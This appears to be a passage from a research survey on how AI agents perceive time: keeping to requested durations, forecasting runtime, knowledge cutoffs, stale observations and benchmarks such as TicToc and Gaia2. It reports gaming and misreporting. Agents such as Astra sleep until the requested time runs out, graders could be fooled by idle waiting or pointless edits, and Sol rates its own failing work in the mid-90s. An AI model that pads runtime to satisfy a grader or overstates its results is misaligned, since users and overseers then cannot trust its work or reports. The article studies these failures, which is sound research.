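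Fable's problem with short requests shows up in both harnesses. It tends to do most of its thinking before it looks at a clock, and then counts the requested time from that first reading. In one Codex run with a requested time of 75 seconds, Fable thought for ten minutes, then looked at the clock to pace itself, and answered after 15 minutes. A timestamp before the first model request would have given it the right starting point but not interrupted the ten minutes of thinking.

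Both harnesses let the model decide when to stop, so the swap doesn't show how much a harness designed for timed work could achieve. Such a harness could call the model again if the model stops early, with a message saying how much time is left. It could also cut off generation at the deadline, though the agent might then have nothing to hand in.

### Negotiating against a deadline

Evidence from a different setting suggests that telling a model the time can change its behavior considerably. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words per minute. The agents knew this rule, so they could have estimated much of the elapsed time from the length of the conversation.

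Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 4% of negotiations when they learned the deadline only at the start, and in 32% when every message came with the number of seconds left. When the limit was five to nine turns instead of a length of time, they reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations. The model could thus finish a negotiation within a limit when it only had to count turns, which are visible in its history. Sehgal and colleagues caution that turn limits also remove the tradeoff between saying more and saving time, so the comparison isn't exact.

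A plain reminder to act with urgency, without any number, led to more deals than the countdown did. Knowing the time left is therefore not enough, since the model also has to act on it by accepting an offer. In another test, agents had to work out the elapsed time themselves before each move. This helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, helped GPT-4.1 less, and slightly hurt GPT-5-mini. A harness that displays the time may need a different format for each model.

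The effect is also less general than the headline figures suggest, since only five of ten model configurations improved significantly with the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either condition, which reflects its negotiating ability more than its sense of time.

Wang and colleagues found a milder response to time pressure. When a user wrote that they were in a hurry, models shortened their answers by an average of 5 to 11%, depending on the question set, with little or no loss of accuracy. The models may only be associating the word "quick" with the word "brief".

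### Forecasts and estimates afterwards

An agent can work for a requested length of time by watching the clock, without forecasting how long the task will take. But a user deciding whether to wait for an answer or go to lunch needs a forecast. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent to predict how long it would take on each task, then timed it in a separate run with no requested duration.

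Most forecasts were too high: 83% of Sol's, 66% of Astra's and 63% of Fable's. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents, but the median runtime was 6 minutes for Sol, 10 for Astra and 13 for Fable. The typical error was a factor of 3.8 for Sol, 2.9 for Astra and 2.6 for Fable. Fable made the best forecasts, partly because its runs happened to be longer, even though it was the worst of the three at keeping to a requested time.

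Forecasts rose roughly in proportion to actual runtimes. Sol mostly overestimated by a steady factor of about three, which a harness could partly correct by dividing its forecasts by that factor. Earlier models' forecasts followed runtimes much less closely. In a preliminary study on rebuilding programs, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both guessed around an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus looked accurate because its runs averaged 85 minutes, while GPT-5.5's averaged 17.5.

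Garikaparthi found the same bias on 68 short tasks, where the median forecast was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. He then chose 11 pairs of tasks in which the one that looked harder finished sooner. GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task in only two pairs, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. But the models have learned that they do some work faster than a person. In AgentTime's preliminary studies, Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for a skilled professional as for itself, and Sol about three times as long.

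Estimating the time afterwards is easier if timestamps and other time cues are still available. The researchers asked how long 23 finished runs from each agent had taken. With access to the session's log, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed the time cues from the transcript, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and the errors of Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6.

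Most of the error for Sol and Astra came from the science questions, which leave little in the transcript to judge by. Without those questions, the error was a factor of 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. Removing the cues also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, so the drop isn't due to timestamps alone. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of 46 replies, which was arguably the better answer, and the researchers had to ask again for a best guess.

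Without the cues, agents may be estimating runtime mostly from the length of the transcript. In another preliminary study, the number of events in a Claude Code session had a correlation of 0.91 with its runtime, and the agent's own estimate had a correlation of 0.86. In Codex, the figures were 0.52 and 0.48. But an earlier post on the project, *your agents are not time aware*, reports that the estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with runtime after controlling for length, so they contain some information beyond length.

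The post also covers AI Village, a project in which agents from several companies work together. When an agent had read another agent's estimate, its own differed by no more than two minutes, compared with 19 minutes in matched controls. Matching estimates in such a group can therefore all come from one wrong guess.

### Sleeping until the time is up

An agent that ends on time may not have worked until the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs whose transcripts they could classify. In 74 of them, Astra rechecked earlier work towards the end, and in 14 it slept after it appeared to have finished. All 14 were among the 49 runs that ended on time on agentic tasks, as opposed to exam questions, so Astra slept in 29% of those. It was still changing its result or running a needed job near the end in 11 of the 49. Sol slept in 3 of its 13 on-time agentic runs, and Fable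 was still working near the end in all four of its own, but four runs are too few to conclude much from.

Models also fill time in less visible ways than sleeping. Asked to work on one science question for 75 seconds, Fable had the answer after about 20, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed. Rechecking an answer is harder to judge, because it sometimes finds a mistake and sometimes repeats a test that has already passed.

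*AgentTime* suggests that control over runtime may come from reinforcement learning that emphasizes duration instructions, though it has no evidence about how any lab trained its models. If a grader rewarded only how closely the actual runtime matched the requested one, a run that slept for 50 minutes of a requested hour would score as well as one that worked for the full hour. Sleeping would probably also be easier to learn, since `sleep` ends at a predictable moment and useful work doesn't. The same concern applies to rewards for using up a time budget, as in *Timely Machine*, which trains models with budgets of seconds.

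Adding the task's score to the reward would help only on some tasks. When Astra was asked to work for the longest time instead of the shortest, its score rose on 23% of tasks, stayed the same on 64%, and fell on the remaining 13% or so. Each agent ran only once per request, so some of the gains are probably luck, and some of the losses must be too. Many tasks are pass or fail, and an agent that passes in five minutes can't do better in twenty. On those tasks, a grader that looks only at the final result can't tell whether the agent spent the extra time working or sleeping.

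A grader could instead check the transcript for progress in the last part of the run, as the researchers did in their review, but an agent could learn to satisfy that check with small, pointless edits. It seems safer to restrict timed training to tasks where more work measurably improves the result, such as optimization problems.

### Whether stopping early is a fault

The scores are a fair reason to stop when the task is done. Astra worked about twelve times longer on the longest requests, but its scores improved on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. At list prices, its duration-following runs cost about $12,000, compared with $9,000 for Fable's and $3,000 for Sol's. Few people who ask a multiple-choice question want to wait 20 minutes for an answer that was ready after one, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko agree that a fast reply is preferable. On this view, Fable's low slope is partly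 reasonable, and the benchmark penalizes Fable for ignoring a request that few users would make.

However, the user asks for a full period of work and may have reasons that the agent doesn't know. Stopping early can also lower the score a lot. On one desktop task, Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and got full marks when asked to work for an hour. Open-ended work has no finishing point, so an agent that uses a third of its time has done less than the user asked.

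Agents are also poor judges of whether they have finished. In the preliminary program-rebuilding study, Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that actually scored below 50%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their results by about 20 points on average, though Opus 5 usually underrated its own. A user therefore has some reason to ask for another half hour even when the agent considers the work complete.

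These points don't excuse Fable's overruns. A person who allows 75 seconds and gets an answer after 15 minutes may have missed a deadline, however good the answer is. AgentTime's instruction sets a target, so the benchmark treats finishing early and finishing late alike, but for many users finishing late is worse.

An agent that finishes early could also state how much time is left and offer to continue. The user, or a harness with a rule for such cases, could then decide. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not determine whether agents do this. Their benchmark counts a run that stops early the same way whether or not it ends with such a message.

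## Knowledge cutoffs and the current date

An agent that tracks elapsed time well can still be wrong about the current year. In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that it was 2025. According to his account, reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, the model "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". He gave it news articles, images and Google Image Search results. Gemini 3 replied that they were AI-generated and pointed to small details in the thumbnails as evidence.

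Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that once he turned it on, the model checked the current headlines, accepted the date and apologized. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* quotes the model's explanation that its pre-training data ended in 2024.

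A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, because the model writes it afterwards and can't inspect its training. Karpathy suspected he had an early version with an outdated system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts at the start of the context. If that prompt contained an old date, Gemini 3 was following those instructions rather than its user. Either way, the articles Karpathy pasted in did not change the answer, but results from the model's own search did.

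### Why models guess too early a year

Training data contain relatively little about the months just before the cutoff, because people keep writing about a month for years afterward. Suppose half of the text about a month appears within a year, and half of what remains appears in each later year. At the cutoff, a model's data would include about 88% of the eventual text about a month three years earlier, 50% for a month one year earlier, and 6% for the month just before. A model that estimates the current date from the period most of its data covers would therefore choose a date that is too early.

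*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found errors in this direction in models that are now long out of date. It used about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2's training data ran to September 2022, but its answers fit 2019 best. Fine-tuning it on 2022 answers to questions that it already sometimes got right raised its 2022 score on new questions by up to 62%, with no date in the prompt. The model had therefore learned some of the newer facts but wasn't using them. Zhao and colleagues only speculated about the cause, suggesting that the training data contained less about recent years.

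*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *effective cutoff* for the date that best matches a model's knowledge of a particular source. The study compared how well models predicted monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia pages. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, yet the model predicted the 2019 versions best. The paper identified two causes: new web crawls contain many old pages, and deduplication software misses near-copies. Both would make a model's guess earlier. The accumulation effect is a separate, plausible explanation that these two papers don't test directly.

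Models also tend to report cutoffs that are too early. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the dates that models give with those their developers publish. Eight models from AI21, Anthropic, Cohere and Google all gave dates earlier than the published ones, by about a month to more than a year and a half. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, gave April 2024, while Anthropic's date was January 2025.

A model's answers may even understate what it can recall. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a model denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onward. When the system prompt put its cutoff in November 2023, the model recalled the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15, 2023.

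### What models assume when told nothing

In the newest measurement, *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues used verb tense. They gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of continuing with *was* or *were* against *is*, *are* or *will*. The first year for which the present or future verbs are more likely is the year the model implicitly treats as current.

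For 13 models that had only been pre-trained, this year differed from the cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. It was one or two years early for eight models, correct for four and a year late for one. The errors are mostly in the expected direction, but they are much smaller than the three-year gap in Llama 2's answers.

The researchers also directly asked the two OLMo 2 models they studied for the current year. Before fine-tuning, the models gave different years depending on how the question was worded. After fine-tuning, both always answered 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added 200 to every year in that data, the smaller model answered 2223. The year a chat model gives therefore depends heavily on the examples its developer used late in training.

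A model that assumed the current date was its exact cutoff date would still be wrong, because people use it later. If a model comes out $g$ months after its cutoff and people use it for $L$ months, the average date of use is $g + L/2$ months after the cutoff. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* (2026) lists a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026. If people use it for a year, the average date of use is 22 months after the cutoff. For GPT-5.5, which came out less than five months after its cutoff, the average is about 11 months.

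In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal demonstration from spring 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 397B reasoned along these lines and answered 2025, which was still a year too early. Five of the ten models answered 2024. Of the three that answered 2026, at least two cited a timestamp they had received.

### Consequences for agents

A model that assumes the date is earlier than it is may treat correct information as an error. In the developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, the model came across dates in 2025 while fixing a script. In its reasoning, it attributed them to a fault in the user's system clock. When the user asked about this, the model apologized and then described April 2025 as about a year away.

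Gemini 3 behaved similarly even with the right date in its prompt. *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* describes how Alice Blair used the model to edit a newsletter about recent AI events. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025, but the model's reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction set in the future. The edits it returned didn't mention this. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a user's post from February 2026, gives more examples. Asked who led the US Department of War, the model searched and answered correctly, but its reasoning described the news reports as alternate reality or satire. In another example, it took the date in the prompt as a further sign that someone was testing it.

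The final answers in that post were nearly always reasonable, so the main harm was the extra tokens and time used. An agent that edits files could do more damage, for instance by "correcting" a valid date.

A model that assumes it is 2024 may also add "2024" to a search query about a product's latest release, and the results will then tend to support the assumption. Prompting advice for Gemini 3 Flash includes telling the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, which suggests that developers had seen it fail to do so. The advice also recommends reminding the model that the year is 2025, a line that became wrong on January 1, 2026 in any prompt that still contained it.

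The same problem probably affects software versions, though this is an inference. An agent that lists a project's dependencies from memory will choose versions from before its cutoff. Old versions usually still install and pass the tests, so nothing alerts the agent that it has missed later security fixes. If the agent finds a version newer than any it knows, it may mistake the number for a typo. Looking up the current version in the package registry avoids both mistakes.

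### Do invented dates in training cause the distrust?

Nobody outside Google knows why Gemini 3 treated correct dates as fictional. Blair speculated that heavy training on evaluations had made the model too quick to assume it was being evaluated. A commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present* suggested it was a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads.

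Pre-training alone might lead a model to treat new texts set after its cutoff as forecasts, plans or fiction. If its data end in January 2025, every text in them that is set in November 2025 is one of these, so reading a new text about that month the same way is consistent with all of its data. This is also an inference.

Reinforcement learning could make the problem worse if the date in the prompt conflicts with the answer key. Suppose a question written in 2024 asks who runs a company, and the answer key still has the 2024 name, but the prompt gives today's date. A model that looks up the current chief executive would get no reward, while one that answers as if it were 2024 would be rewarded. Many such tasks would teach the model to ignore the date. An invented date wouldn't create this pressure if it had no effect on the score.

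The most closely related experiment suggests that using the same date throughout training isn't harmful in itself. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller OLMo 2 model with the system prompt "The current year is 2023". They then put each year from 1900 to 2250 in the prompt and asked for the current year. The model gave the year in the prompt 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a version fine-tuned without that line. Training with a single fixed date had taught the model to use whatever date was in its prompt.

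However, this was a small model learning from example answers, and 2023 was consistent with the rest of its data. Testing the concern properly would require training two copies of an agent, one with frozen dates and one with dates that vary and affect the correct answer, then comparing how they respond to a date long after their cutoff.

### Supplying the date

The easiest remedy is to write the date into the system prompt, but how well this works depends on the model. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, three Qwen 3.5 models always answered with the year stated in the prompt, while the largest Gemma 3 model did so for only 30% of the years tested.

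The verb-tense measure hardly changed. For the small OLMo 2 model trained with a date line, verb tense matched the year in the prompt 1.7% of the time, and the best result for any model was 53%. A model can therefore state the right year while still using verb tenses that fit the old one. It is an open question whether an agent's other habits, such as the year it adds to a search, follow the stated year or the older one.

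A date in the system prompt also becomes outdated. If an agent opens a pull request on Monday and the harness wakes it on Wednesday, the prompt still has Monday's date. Changing the date at the top would invalidate the prompt cache. Appending a new line with the date adds a few tokens, but the history then contains two dates and the model has to use the later one. Codex has an option that does this by inserting the current time before model requests.

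A clock tool gives the right time whenever the model calls it, but a model that assumes it knows the year may not call it. Search worked for Karpathy, but in the February 2026 examples Gemini 3's reasoning treated its search results as simulated. Search results also mix old and new pages, so they are a poor substitute for a clock.

### A conversation resumed a month later

Even an agent that accepts the date may not act on it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that built NightWatch, tested this in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* with five models and synthetic conversations in Chinese. In one, a user books a medical check-up for May 6. The assistant's notes include instructions to fast beforehand and the user's earlier plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow. The user then returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening.

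Only a simulated clock changes, while the conversation and question stay the same. One day before the appointment, the agent should help the user prepare. A month after it, the agent should no longer help with preparations, but it shouldn't assume that the user attended. Fetching the booking record again, the usual fix for a stale observation, wouldn't help because the record is still accurate.

When the prompt gave no date, the four models that showed their reasoning called the clock tool in 93.5% of cases. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, called it in 1 of 42 cases. But when the appointment had already passed, 42 of the 92 answers that followed a clock call still treated it as upcoming.

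In the conditions where the models received the time but no further help, they wrote in 342 of 346 reasoning traces that the appointment had passed. In 116 of those cases, they still treated it as upcoming in the final answer. Four of the five models also scored 69 or 70 out of 70 on a separate test of date arithmetic, so a lack of arithmetic skill doesn't explain the errors.

The researchers then varied how the time reached the agent. The table gives the share of answers given after the appointment that still treated it as upcoming, compared with the same cases when the agent had only a clock tool.

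| What the harness supplied | Clock tool only | With the added information |
|---|---|---|
| Current date in the user's message | 60% | 24% |
| Clock result already in the history | 59% | 26% |
| Both dates and whether the appointment has passed | 59% | 0% |

The models made more errors after a longer gap. With the clock result already in the history, 18 of 93 answers were wrong after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days. Su and colleagues suggest that the models read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as relative to the day the user returns. The test makes this mistake easy, since the notes contain a plan for "tonight" and the question asks for one. The error rates therefore probably overstate how often the mistake would happen in ordinary use.

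Both the model and the harness had a large effect on the error rate. With the clock tool alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 20 of 24 cases wrong after checking the time, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got none of 21 wrong. Stating that the date had passed removed the error for all five models, including qwen3-vl-plus.

With that fix, just over half of the answers contained wording associated with a completed event, although nothing in the record showed that the user had attended. The count includes hedged mentions, so the share of unfounded claims is lower. The fix also requires the harness to know which stored date the question concerns. This was easy in the experiment, where each conversation had one main appointment, but an assistant with months of notes would have to work it out.

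In another condition, which required only the current date, the user asked for advice as of a named day. None of 69 answers given 30 days after the appointment treated it as upcoming. A harness could add an "as of" date to every question in a resumed conversation, though Su and colleagues didn't test this at 120 days.

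## TicToc: deciding when an earlier observation is out of date

Much of what an agent looks up goes out of date, unlike the booking record in Su and colleagues' test. An agent that looked something up earlier in a conversation has to decide whether to reuse the result or look it up again.

An agent can err by answering from a stale observation, or by repeating a tool call when the result cannot have changed. Suppose a user asks for a share price and the text of a published regulation, then asks for both again. After a minute, the price has probably moved, so the agent should look it up again, but looking up the regulation again would waste time and tokens. After a month, the old price is useless, and the regulation is probably the same but may have changed.

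If information changes at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance that it has changed after a time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. Fetching it again is worthwhile when

$$(1 - e^{-\lambda t})\,L > c,$$

where $L$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of the call. For a regulation that changes every two years on average, the chance is about one in a million after a minute and 4% after a month. After a month, the agent should therefore fetch it again if a wrong answer would cost more than about 25 times as much as the call. That is likely if the user is about to file a tax return, and less so if the user is only curious.

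*Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) uses a comparable rule for an agent that keeps a list of beliefs about its environment. Before each action, the agent scores how urgently each belief needs checking. It checks the most urgent belief if that score is above a threshold and the agent has checks left in its budget. Each check takes a step the agent could have used for the task.

### How TicToc measures the decision

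*Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduced TicToc, a test of how well agents decide when an earlier observation is out of date. (*Dated Data* is by a different Cheng.) The first version, from October 2025, had 34 scenarios. The version published in July 2026 as *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* has 76, including ones about baggage policies, hotel bookings and live auctions.

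GPT-4o wrote the conversations from handwritten examples. GPT-4.1 and then human reviewers removed the flawed ones, leaving 1,864. In each, the agent has already used a tool, and the user's last message depends on the result. The user may ask for the same price again, compare two prices from earlier, or retry a booking that failed. The last message can't contain a hint such as "try again now".

Each conversation comes in three copies that differ only in the gap before the last message. The gaps vary around these averages:

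| How fast the information changes | Scenarios | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 29 | Airline baggage policy | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Occasionally | 25 | Hotel rooms | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Rapidly | 22 | Share prices | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

To decide whether an earlier observation is out of date, the model usually has to consider both how much time has passed and the kind of information. A share price may be out of date after three minutes, but a baggage policy probably is not.

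Students and paid online workers voted on what the agent should do, on a scale from 0 (answer directly) to 3 (call the tool). According to a summary by co-author Zahra Sodagar, the researchers kept 3,016 clear cases out of 5,592. People preferred a tool call in 1,112 and a direct answer in 1,904. TicToc leaves out the remaining cases, nearly half, because the right choice was unclear even to people. The votes show what people consider reasonable, not whether the information had actually changed. The voting instructions mentioned the time gap and how quickly the information changes, but not the consequences of a mistake.

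The score is the normalized alignment rate, the average of a model's accuracy on the two groups of cases. If $a$ is how often the model calls the tool when people wanted a call, and $b$ how often it does so when they didn't, the score is

$$\frac{a + (1 - b)}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a - b}{2}.$$

A model that is right on 90% of the cases that need a call and 30% of those that don't has $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.7$, so it scores 60%. Always calling the tool and never calling it both score 50%. Under plain accuracy, a model that never calls the tool would score 63%, because most of the clear cases don't need a call.

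### What models do with timestamps

Without timestamps, the 18 models scored close to 50%, and the best scored just above 55%. These scores are weak evidence of the models' judgment, because nothing in the conversation showed how much time had passed. Even when every message had a timestamp, no model scored above 65%. By the formula, the best model called the tool at most 30 percentage points more often when a call was needed than when it wasn't.

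With timestamps, most models called the tool more often in both groups. They also called it more in longer conversations, even when the time gaps were similar. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns as a substitute for elapsed time. Another possibility is that longer conversations contain more tool calls for the model to imitate.

Letting the models reason first made little difference. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in 1 to 3% of their reasoning traces and used any time-related word in 9 to 16%. In a quarter of its cases, the 1.7-billion-parameter model concluded that it could answer directly but then called the tool anyway, compared with about 2% of cases for models with at least 8 billion parameters. These contradictions accounted for 61% of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's needless calls.

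A general reminder in the prompt to be aware of elapsed time had almost no effect. A longer prompt with worked examples, such as remeasuring a plant's soil moisture after four days but not after five minutes, helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably and most other models very little. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 65% ceiling may not hold for current ones.

In an extra experiment, the researchers added the elapsed time to the messages alongside the absolute timestamps, for example "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better than with absolute timestamps alone, and a few gained between 1 and 4 points, so the difficulty isn't subtracting one timestamp from another.

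Su and colleagues removed the error entirely by stating that an appointment had passed. That statement contained the conclusion the model needed, whereas "2 minutes passed" leaves the model to judge whether two minutes is a long time for a share price. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A harness could supply the conclusion for the share price too, by marking a result as expired, if the developer of each tool stated how long its results stay valid.

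Models can skip a redundant tool call when the decision is simpler. When Su and colleagues put the current date in the user's message, the four models with visible reasoning called the clock tool in 18% of cases, down from 94%.

### Training the judgment

Cheng and colleagues also trained five open models of up to 8 billion parameters with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method uses pairs of responses and makes the one people preferred more likely relative to the other. With $y_w$ as the preferred response and $y_l$ as the rejected one, the loss for each pair is

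$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_l)} - \delta\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ the probability under the original model, $\beta$ a constant and $\sigma$ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers added the margin $\delta = |S - 1.5|$, where $S$ is the average vote. A unanimous case has a margin of 1.5, so the model must separate the two responses clearly, and a near tie has a margin close to 0.

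The formula in TicToc was meant to give near ties very little influence, but it weakens them less than intended. At the start of training, a case with $S = 1.6$ still moves the weights about 64% as much as a unanimous one.

The models trained on 50 scenarios, and the researchers tested them on the other 26. All five improved by a wide margin, though the paper's text gives no figures. This is good evidence that the weak scores come partly from a lack of training, not only from a lack of information. But the test scenarios use the same nine kinds of gap as the training scenarios, so a model could get some cases right just by learning to always check again after three months and never after three seconds. A stricter test would use gaps that weren't in the training data.

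### A hidden channel for elapsed time

A timestamp in the prompt is ordinary text, which a long context can bury and a malicious web page can contradict. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, instead feed the elapsed time directly into the model's internal layers. Their system converts the number of seconds into 31 values: sines and cosines on 15 time scales from two seconds to a week, plus a logarithm. Small trained components turn these values into a scaling factor $\gamma$ and a shift $\beta$ for the layer's internal state $h$:

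$$h' = h + \alpha\,(\gamma h + \beta).$$

The gate $\alpha$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the original Qwen2.5-3B. The researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained additional parameters, about 0.3% of the total.

Each question describes a situation in words and offers four actions. For example, if a cached result is valid for 300 seconds, the model should reuse it after 200 seconds and refresh it after 400. Other questions involve background jobs, deadlines, usage quotas and idle sessions.

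| Model and source of the elapsed time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained, no time | 37% |
| Untrained, time in the prompt | 37% |
| Trained, no time | 55% |
| Trained, time through the hidden channel | 93% |
| Trained, time in the prompt | 99% |

As in TicToc, putting the time in the prompt helped the model little until it was trained to use it. After training, the prompt worked better than the hidden channel. The hidden channel still affected the model's choices. When it supplied the time from a different question, accuracy fell to 33%, and about nine in ten predictions matched the action that would have been right for the wrong time. (This counts only questions where that action was available and differed from the correct one.) A faulty clock would therefore mislead this model without any sign in the text.

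The training also transferred poorly to questions about quotas alone, where the model's accuracy was 51%. It had seen quotas in training only in combination with other rules, and it often kept waiting for a quota that had already reset. A few lines of code answer every question in the benchmark correctly, and Siavoshian and colleagues recommend code for simple expiry checks. The hidden channel also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use a model through a company's servers don't have.

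### Files, branches and test results

Coding agents collect observations that other people's work can make stale. An agent may have read a configuration file that a colleague has since edited, or compared its work with a main branch that has since changed. A test run that passed yesterday covers only the commit it ran on. Martin Monperrus, in *coding agents sense of time*, recommends that the harness add a start time, end time and duration to every shell result. This takes little effort, but TicToc suggests that untrained models may not make much use of the timing information.

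For code, the harness can often check for changes directly by comparing a file's current contents with the version the agent read, or the latest commit with the one the tests ran on. There is then no need to judge from elapsed time whether an observation is out of date, and the remaining problem is getting the model to act on the change.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give the example of an agent that reads an online shop's free-shipping threshold as $100. The threshold then drops to $50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked whether a $60 order ships free, the agent wrongly answers no.

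To measure such errors, they put documents containing an altered fact in a folder and restored the original as soon as the agent had read the false version. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40 under four harnesses.

| Model | No warning | Alert that the file changed | Mandatory comparison of old and new text | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
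| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

The alert helped mainly when the model then reread the file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread the file and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. The researchers' own system, Concord, links each observation to its source file and updates the history itself instead of relying on the model to reread. After a small edit, it replaces the old text. After a larger edit, it removes the old text and makes the model reread the file. Concord used 46% fewer tokens than the mandatory comparison, but the token count doesn't show that changing earlier history invalidates the prompt cache from that point on.

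The perfect scores come from a small test in which Concord could detect every edit. The prototype tracks only changes made through one editing tool, so it would miss a colleague's edit in another program. It also doesn't update the model's own plans and summaries, even if they depend on the old text. The results without a warning may be too favorable, because the questions come from a public dataset and a model may have learned some of the true answers in training, whereas it wouldn't have learned a shop's new shipping threshold.

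Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, also found that showing an agent the new value worked much better than reminding it. Claude Opus 5 had to book a clinic session whose location changed after the agent had seen it. It succeeded in none of 16 attempts with no extra information, in 2 with a reminder and a link to the source, and in 15 when the confirmation step showed the current location. But when a policy limit changed during an insurance claim, Opus 5 rechecked it without a reminder and got all 10 cases right. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 1 of 10 to 9 of 10 when the approval step showed the current policy. The samples are small, but they show that how reliably a model rechecks can vary between tasks.

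An agent's context can also contain stale information before the agent fetches anything. Claude Code and Codex load a project's instruction file at the start of each session, and developers seldom update these files. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested both agents on 40 projects and found that they mostly followed an outdated file rather than the current code. The paper attributes this to training that gives instructions priority over tool output, as a defense against prompt injection. With a one-sentence fix, the agents followed the code in nine out of ten choices.

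Agents may not notice that an instruction has failed. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) studied runs in which the instruction file gave an outdated test command. The test program found no tests and exited with an error, but the agents had piped its output through a command that shortens it, so the shell reported success. In 19 of Claude Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check of the bug fix ran no tests. The paper suggests, but does not test, having harnesses flag paths in the file that don't exist.

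The outdated command changed how the agents worked but not whether they fixed the bug, so a grader that scores only the final code would miss the empty test runs.

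## Gaia2: a simulated phone whose clock keeps running

In Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, time keeps passing while the agent works, unlike in TicToc, where time has passed before the model's decision and nothing changes while the model makes it. The agent is an assistant on a simulated phone with twelve apps, including email, chat, a calendar, a shop and a taxi service. Friends reply, orders fall through and new products go on sale whether or not the agent is doing anything, including while the model is generating its next action.

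Gaia2 runs on Agents Research Environments (ARE), an open-source platform that Meta introduced with the benchmark in *ARE* (2025). Every scenario has an automatic grader, so developers can also use the platform for reinforcement learning.

### Events, the queue and notifications

An app in ARE is a set of tools that work on the same stored data. Read tools, such as searching the inbox, leave the data as it is, and write tools, such as sending an email, change it. The twelve apps have 101 tools in total. The platform logs everything that happens as an event with its time, whether the agent, the user or the simulation causes it.

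A scenario's author schedules events in advance, either at an absolute time or relative to another event. Relative times are useful because the author can't know when the agent will act. A friend's reply, for instance, should arrive a minute after the agent's question, whenever the agent asks it. The events form a dependency graph, in which each event can happen only after all the events it depends on. Some events also have a condition. For example, a ride may be cancelled only if the agent has booked one. The simulation keeps events in a queue sorted by time and works through it as the clock advances.

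The agent doesn't see all of this. A notification policy lists the kinds of event that produce a message in the agent's context:

- At the low setting, the agent hears only from the user.
- At the medium setting, which Gaia2 uses by default, it also learns about incoming emails and chat messages, calendar changes by other people, and cancelled orders or rides.
- At the high setting, it also learns about things like new products, discount codes and apartment listings.

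The notification setting affects which skill a scenario tests. One of Meta's example tasks is to buy red running shoes as soon as they become available in size 6 for under $100. At the medium setting, a new item in the shop produces no notification, so the agent has to keep checking the shop. If the task is to react to an email, the agent can wait for the notification.

The harness inserts notifications at the start of each turn. If a reply arrives while the model is generating, the model sees it only on the next turn.

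### Thinking moves the clock

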